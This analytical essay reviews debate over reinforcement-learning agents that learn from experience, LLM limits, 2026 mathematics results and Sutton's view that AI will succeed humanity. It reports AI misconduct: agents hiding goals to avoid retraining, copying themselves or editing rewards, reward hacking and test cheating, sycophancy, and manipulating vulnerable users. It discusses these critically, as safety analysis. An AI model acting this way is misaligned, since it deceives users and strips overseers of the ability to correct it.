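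An agent that keeps learning will usually correct such errors, because it tries the plan, gets a disappointing reward and updates its estimate. Byrnes accepts this but notes that the agent may deliberately avoid the situations that would correct it, or do something irreversible, such as copying itself elsewhere or editing its own reward function.

Byrnes then asks why developers couldn't fix problems as they appear. Developers already train an agent, look at what it does and, if they dislike the result, switch it off, change the reward and try again. He expects this to keep working for a good while and to produce profitable products. It fails once an agent can plan around it. An agent that wants something its developers don't can foresee that they will retrain it if they find out, so its best plan may include hiding what it wants. Earlier warning signs may not help much, because developers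 would train away the visible behaviour and consider the problem solved.

Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to point to the outer loop. He imagines it choosing weights for 100 measurements, such as body mass index and company profits, and calls the result "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If every available reward function leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

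The logic is sound, but the premise that all the reward functions are bad is harder to establish. Byrnes argues for it with examples and offers to find the loophole in any reward function anyone writes down. He also admits that his picture of 100 weights is a guess at a vague proposal. A neural network that reads whole conversations might be able to penalise imprisoning the user, which a weighted sum of steps and sleep cannot. Byrnes replies that an agent would still game a learned reward function, only in a different way. Silver and Sutton have given no reason to think otherwise, since they don't specify the network, its training data or how feedback changes it.

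### Silver, Sutton and the commenters

In an excerpt from DeepMind's podcast that Byrnes reproduces, Silver imagines a system that understands people's signals of distress and happiness and whose overall goal is to support human well-being. If making paperclips began to upset people, the system would start to optimise for something else. Silver also said he didn't want to claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research was still needed.

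The proposal describes what a good system would do but doesn't explain how to build one. Byrnes points out that if signs of happiness raise the reward, the agent can earn more by forcing people to show them, or by altering people so that they do. He also distinguishes understanding distress from caring about it. A hunter can understand what an animal wants and still kill it. An agent will treat avoiding distress as a goal in itself only if its training gives it that motive.

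Sutton replied to Byrnes on X, and Byrnes answered him there. In his other public remarks, Sutton mostly challenges the fear of AI. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked why people were already worried about AIs when "they don't even exist yet". He told a Shanghai conference that September that certain organisations and people who benefit from the fear of AI were stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In neither remark did he explain how to write a safe reward function. Byrnes fairly answers the first by pointing out that *The Era of Experience* itself reasons in detail about agents that don't exist yet.

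One commenter on the post thought that human feedback would rule out the crude examples, because an agent would receive negative feedback long before it was able to coerce anyone. Byrnes replied that a strong learner goes on to find strategies that its early lessons seemed to exclude, just as AlphaZero can discover a queen sacrifice after learning early on that losing a queen is bad. The commenter was more worried that the agent would learn a strange substitute for what people want, or propose plans that merely look good to them.

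Another commenter hoped that reward hacking would hold back capabilities too. If agents cheat on every test, developers can't build very powerful ones until they solve the problem, and the solution might also help with alignment. Byrnes doubted this, because a person could give an agent a project such as earning a billion dollars and press a reward button only after checking the bank account. An agent that could learn from such rare rewards could be extremely useful until it could seize the button. The commenter replied that an agent acting in the world for that long would have many loopholes to exploit, so developers would need to solve much of the problem first.

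A third reader suggested that a sympathiser of Silver might call the sketch insufficient but argue that researchers will have time to improve it before AI becomes dangerous. This is probably the best defence of the paper. It depends on people being able to recognise a failure while they can still correct it, and Byrnes thinks that will stop being true. He also notes that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution, though he guesses that it does.

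Byrnes himself hopes for a different kind of reward. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he argues that the human drives behind morality and friendship respond to what a person is thinking as well as to outward behaviour. Curiosity rewards in RL are already of this type, but nobody yet knows how to write such a reward function for kindness.

### How far the critique reaches language models

Byrnes assumes an agent whose behaviour comes almost entirely from RL. He is more optimistic about LLMs, because pre-training teaches them to continue text as its human authors would. He takes an LLM's kind behaviour as some evidence that it isn't hiding indifference, since it inherited its habits from people. An RL agent that observes kind people learns how they behave, but that doesn't give it a reason to behave the same way.

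The critique therefore applies most directly to an agent trained without human data, which Sequoia says Ineffable plans to build, and less directly to an LLM that later learns from experience. In April 2025 Byrnes thought that LLMs' abilities came overwhelmingly from pre-training, but he already saw more bad behaviour as RL's share grew. OpenAI's o3 shows how important that share has become, because it is far more capable than GPT-4o with almost the same pre-training loss. Its motives may not have changed as much as its abilities, but each increase in RL makes it riskier to rely on habits inherited from human text.

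### What happens when models learn from users

Learning from users can work well. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on corrections by developers at Tencent Cloud. Their system records the model's suggestion, waits until the developer has finished with that part of the file, and treats the code left there as the right answer. A second model trims that code to the length of a useful suggestion. The share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and results kept improving with more data.

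Developers have to work with the code they keep, so their corrections are likely to be careful. But the model learns to reproduce their final code rather than search for whatever earns the most approval. This makes the method safer than Silver and Sutton's scheme but less ambitious, since the model has no direct way to discover code that developers wouldn't write.

OpenAI had a worse experience with a reward based on approval. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company corrected the mistake quickly, as Silver and Sutton would hope, but users in its early tests had seemed to like the new model, so their approval did not reveal the problem.

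In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied a more extreme version by training language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others normally. An outer loop that measured average satisfaction could easily miss this.

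Reward hacking also occurs when a program does the scoring. In 2025 METR reported that o3 tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. METR suspected that the rates differed because the model could see the scoring code in the research tasks. These results show that capable models will exploit a faulty reward when they can find the fault. But even Byrnes would not treat them as proof that retraining has stopped working, since he expected developers to fix o3's dishonesty soon with ordinary methods.

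### When feedback confuses means with ends

A user can be honest, attentive and free from manipulation and still give feedback that badly misleads an agent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that can't tell the difference will keep serving her vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

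They use an agent that moves between three states to show how much damage this confusion can do. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. It occasionally moves from there to an unpleasant intermediate state with a reward of −1. It can then stay there or go on to the goal, which gives a large reward and returns it to the ordinary state.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the ordinary state has a 1 in 100 chance of success. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a step. Suppose also that the learned reward function wrongly gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, because people value it as the way to the goal. The full cycle then appears to earn 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 a step, while staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 5 a step. The agent therefore never leaves the intermediate state,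 and the person's actual reward is −1 a step, the worst possible result.

A fitness agent might make the same mistake with medical check-ups. The user dislikes check-ups but is pleased whenever the agent books one, because they help the user stay healthy. If the reward network treats that pleasure as the goal, the agent will book check-ups endlessly.

Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard method of learning rewards from human choices can cause this. The method assumes that people compare two short pieces of behaviour only by the reward within them. If people also consider what is likely to follow, and each piece is a single step, the method learns their value function and treats it as the reward. With longer pieces, it learns a mixture of the reward and the value function.

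The proof of severe harm covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can't reach the most rewarding states often but can linger in unpleasant states that lead to them. Many long-term goals fit this description. This is a particular problem for Silver and Sutton because a user who rates a fitness plan halfway through is partly predicting whether it will work, and the outer loop would build that prejudgement into the reward.

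## Sutton's defence on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and the replies

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton treated LLMs trained by trial and error as an early sign of the era of experience. Sutton was much more critical that September, telling Patel that LLMs start in the wrong place. Patel defended the usual view among LLM researchers that a model trained on human text is a good foundation for learning from experience.

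### Do language models predict the world?

Sutton's basic complaint is that an LLM learns what a person would say, whereas a world model predicts what will happen. Patel objected that a model could hardly imitate trillions of words of internet text without learning about the world the text describes. Sutton answered that people have a world model and the LLM only mimics them.

Patel pointed out that an LLM will predict a user's reply if asked. Sutton didn't count this as a real prediction because the LLM wouldn't be surprised if it were wrong, by which he meant that its weights wouldn't change. Patel said that models do adjust within a conversation, for example when they abandon a failing approach halfway through a maths problem.

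Sutton's argument about what an LLM knows is weak. Repair guides and laboratory reports record what happened after someone acted, so an LLM that learns to continue them learns about consequences. Developers can also train an LLM on consequences directly, as Zhang and colleagues did when they taught models to predict the results of their own actions. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) adds that people who say LLMs lack a world model are defining the term by how a system learned, not by what it can do. Sutton's point about surprise is stronger, because a correction an LLM makes during a conversation is lost afterwards unless it is saved.

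### Goals and ground truth

Sutton follows the AI pioneer John McCarthy in defining intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. When Patel suggested that an LLM's goal is to predict the next token, Sutton said this wasn't a goal, because predicting the tokens doesn't influence them.

Patel called pre-training a good *prior*, meaning a starting belief that later evidence can correct. Sutton replied that a prior has to be about something. Without a goal, he argued, there is no right thing to say, and so no truth for the prior to approximate.

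The argument works for a model that has only been pre-trained. Once developers add a reward, they define a right answer and can measure how often the model gives it. Suppose a network with random weights would solve a problem once in a trillion attempts and a pre-trained one once in a hundred. Trial and error can quickly improve the pre-trained network, but the random one may never earn a reward. When Patel brought up the model that had just won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that developers had in some way given it the goal of finding a proof.

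Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told Patel in an October 2025 interview that he had once tried to build an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Random typing and clicking earned so little reward that the agent couldn't start learning. Developers now build such agents on top of LLMs.

### Imitation as very short reinforcement learning

In his October reflections, Patel describes imitation as RL with one-token episodes. The model guesses the next token, and its reward depends on how well it predicted what the human wrote.

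The algebra supports him up to a point. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the human's token. Pre-training changes the weights in the direction that most increases log p, written ∇log p. An RL agent that picks one token, and earns 1 for matching the human and 0 otherwise, has an expected reward of p. Its weights therefore move, on average, along

∇p = p ∇log p

The RL and imitation signals have the same direction, but the RL signal is only p times as strong. If p is 0.001, the imitation signal is a thousand times stronger. Demonstrations therefore help most when the learner would almost never find the answer alone.

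In a one-token episode, the agent's choice earns a score and affects nothing else, so the agent never finds out where the choice would have led, which is the information Sutton thinks is missing. Patel accepts that matching a human's words isn't the same as learning the truth, but he thinks the results in mathematics and coding show that such imitation helps a model learn the truth later.

### Squirrels and schoolchildren

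Sutton denies that imitation is a basic way for animals to learn. Infants wave their hands and move their eyes without examples to copy, he told Patel, and anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel replied with the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting. Making the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat safely take so many steps, he said, that nobody could work them all out, so young hunters have to copy their elders. Sutton agreed but called such copying a small addition to trial and error.

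Sutton made the point more precisely on Sequoia's podcast in 2026, saying that a child can hear the word "Paris", but nobody can show the child which muscles to move to say it. Javed added that if he moved his mouth exactly as Sutton does, he would make a different sound. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, agrees that animals watch demonstrations but almost never have someone else control their movements, which would be equivalent to supervised learning.

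This is a difference between animals and LLMs, but it isn't obviously a defect in LLMs. When a person writes "Paris", an LLM can produce the same word, so copying works for text in a way that it can't for muscles. The argument is stronger for robots. Sutton treats animals as an inspiration for AI, not as a constraint on it.

Karpathy's main objection is that animals don't start from scratch. A baby zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, so evolution must have supplied most of the skill. Developers can't rerun evolution, and Karpathy calls pre-training "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network a starting point.

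When they spoke, Patel questioned the analogy. He argued that human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution seems to supply a way of learning, while pre-training supplies knowledge. Karpathy thought the objection was fair, but said that pre-training also teaches a network how to learn from its context. He would like to keep that ability and remove much of the knowledge, because models rely on what they have memorized and do poorly on anything unlike what is on the internet. This is quite close to Sutton's worry about human data, although Karpathy still wants to start with that data.

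### Does gradient descent generalise?

Sutton also told Patel that nothing in gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, makes a network generalise well. It finds a solution to the problems the network was trained on. If several solutions fit, only some will work on new problems, and researchers have to keep adjusting the system until they get one that does.

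Taken literally, this claim is too strong, because gradient descent does favour some solutions over others. Suppose a network has two weights that must add up to 2. Infinitely many pairs work, including (2, 0) and (5, −3), but gradient descent on the squared error, starting from (0, 0), always changes both weights equally and ends at (1, 1). Still, the solutions it favours aren't guaranteed to work on new problems, and Sutton cites catastrophic forgetting as an example of bad generalisation.

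As evidence of generalisation, Patel cited LLMs' progress from sums to Olympiad problems and coding agents' growing skill at choosing among many workable designs. Sutton replied that nobody knows what an LLM was trained on, and that finding the only possible answer to a problem isn't generalisation. His first objection matters much less for problems that nobody had solved before.

### The bitter lesson

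In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997 a program based on massive search defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. The same pattern followed in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Building in knowledge helped in the short term, but progress then levelled off, and methods based on search and learning overtook the knowledge-based ones.

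Both sides of the LLM debate cite the essay. LLM researchers see LLMs as a simple method that improves with more computation, and Karpathy says they routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled". Sutton objects that LLMs depend on a limited stock of human knowledge. In 2026 he told Sequoia that they are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they scaled up enormously by absorbing the internet, but its limits will eventually hold them back.

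The history in the essay isn't clear evidence that LLMs will lose. The losing systems mostly contained ideas that researchers had put in by hand, while the winning speech systems learned from huge training sets, as LLMs do. Sutton is extending the lesson from hand-built knowledge to human data, and his best precedent is Go. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, played better than AlphaGo, which started from them.

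Patel asked why developers couldn't start with an LLM and then add learning from experience. Sutton said that starting with human knowledge didn't have to be bad, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that people become attached to the human-knowledge approach and lose to those whose methods scale. This is a claim about how researchers behave, drawn from a handful of cases, and it doesn't show that an LLM must be a bad starting point. Sutton also said that the bitter lesson describes one 70-year period and needn't apply to the next.

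Even AlphaGo is a weak example of human knowledge turning out badly, since it was already superhuman. Patel adds that AlphaZero used much more computation. He borrows OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pre-training data to fossil fuels. Fossil fuels will run out, but civilisation couldn't have gone from water wheels to solar panels without them. Patel expects LLMs to be the first AI with general human-level ability, and expects the systems they build next to follow Sutton's vision.

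### Sutton's softer line in 2026

Sutton sounded more conciliatory on Sequoia's podcast. He said prior and learned knowledge "should be friends" but had been enemies in practice. He called LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough and guessed that fluent language was "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". That is a larger share than he implied when he told Patel that language was a small veneer on what people share with squirrels.

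His main complaint was now that an LLM's weights never change after its release, and Javed had no objection to pre-training. The remaining disagreement is much narrower than the one with Patel, who had already accepted that the lack of continual learning was a gap.

Patel also thinks LLMs learn very little from each attempt at a task. A reward based only on whether the final answer was right carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt took tens of thousands of tokens. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, the average is about 0.08 bits per attempt. Sutton's remedy is a world model that learns from everything the agent observes. Patel suggests that an LLM might use RL to learn when and how to fine-tune itself, but he doesn't know whether this would work.

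An LLM takes in far more per token from its context than from its training text. Patel estimates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights per token of training text and 320 kilobytes in working memory per token of context, around 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. Sutton wants the agent to turn today's experience into lasting knowledge, and a larger working memory would only postpone the problem.

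By December 2025 Patel had moved closer to Sutton's view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described how companies build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using Excel. He argued that this approach "is doomed" if a human-like learner really is close.

### The mathematics results

In 2026, LLMs solved problems far beyond Olympiad level. Williams (2026) describes six months of this progress in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, the first somewhat famous problem solved by an LLM. OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September and released 706 significant results at once in October.

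On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs.

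The timing surprised many people. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams points out that the conclusion was expected, because mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true.

Claude is an LLM, so it began with human text. According to Karpathy, the leading labs now routinely follow pre-training with RL. Patel says the Olympiad winners were trained the same way, and that nobody yet knows how to reach that level by RL from scratch. The results are strong evidence that an LLM can be a good starting point for discovery, at least in mathematics. They don't show how much pre-training and RL each contributed, or that imitation alone would have been enough.

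People also helped with the Riemann proof. Alpöge began with an easier setting, then steered the work towards one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. In an earlier attempt, which Anthropic described that August, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new related result.

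Sutton had given Patel his reply before any of this happened. He said that mathematics is like standard planning, because a system only has to work out the consequences of known assumptions, whereas "the empirical world has to be learned". In 2026 he made the same point about Lean and Go, where the rules determine exactly what each move does.

The reply fits the Riemann proof, but mathematicians had known the rules for 167 years without finding a proof. Williams quotes Tao as saying in March 2026 that people prize such problems partly because a solution should require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. Javed says current AI systems completely lack the ability to form new abstractions. If mathematicians find an important new concept in the proof and can trace it to Claude, Javed will have been wrong, at least about mathematics. No one can tell yet, because the proof is still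 too long and rough.

### Known rules or a definite test?

Sutton expects LLMs to do well where the rules are known. Others think the important question is whether a task has a definite test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI safety advocate, said the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks.

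Williams similarly suggests that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If so, AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

If so, the more likely cause is the lack of a definite test, not the lack of known rules. Live software systems behave in ways that nobody fully understands, yet coding agents have improved rapidly, probably because tests quickly show whether a program works. No such test shows which finding in a report matters most. Sutton's distinction may still matter for robots, or for an assistant that has to learn one client's habits.

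The gap isn't a reason to start from scratch, either. An agent that learns only from experience also needs a reward, and if nobody can reliably judge which of two reports is better, it is no better off than an LLM. Silver and Sutton would look for measured consequences, such as whether readers made better decisions afterwards. But those results would come late and depend on many things besides the report.

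### Succession to AI

Near the end of the interview, Sutton argued that AIs, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is today:

1. Humanity has no unified government and no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

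Patel accepted all four steps and the conclusion too readily. Countries that disagree about most things can still agree to restrict one technology, so a lack of consensus doesn't prove that nobody could prevent superintelligence. The claim about power depends on what goals the AIs have and whether people can keep control of them, which the two sides of the alignment debate dispute. The conclusion is also broad enough to cover both people who improve their own minds and AIs that displace everyone else.

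Sutton encourages people to welcome the change. He ranks the arrival of designed intelligence with the formation of stars, planets and life, and says people can choose to see AIs as their offspring. Patel replied that kinship wouldn't be enough reason to feel comfortable handing over power, since the Nazis were human too and nobody should feel comfortable handing power to a generation of them. Sutton said most people have little influence over the world anyway, and that humanity's poor record makes him open to change. He wants people to concentrate on their own lives and families, and thinks it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go their way.

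Patel suggested treating AIs as good parents treat their children. He said parents shouldn't plan for a daughter to run Intel, but they can teach her to be honest and to refuse to do harm, in case she becomes powerful. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel doubted it but said parents manage without them. Sutton accepted that people could pass on general principles, and added that any change should be voluntary. He also expected children to go on developing values that seem strange to their parents.

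Letting users steer agents, as the paper promises, fits Sutton's preference for local goals, since a user can tell a fitness agent what to pursue without settling the values of humanity. But it fits badly with his argument about succession, because users can correct an agent only while they have power over it, and Sutton expects power to pass to the most intelligent. Users could lose that power to an agent that learns to evade correction, like the one Byrnes describes. Patel's approach could outlast human control, much as a well-raised child still behaves decently after leaving home. But parents start with a child who already has human drives, and Silver and Sutton don't explain how an agent trained from scratch would acquire anything similar.
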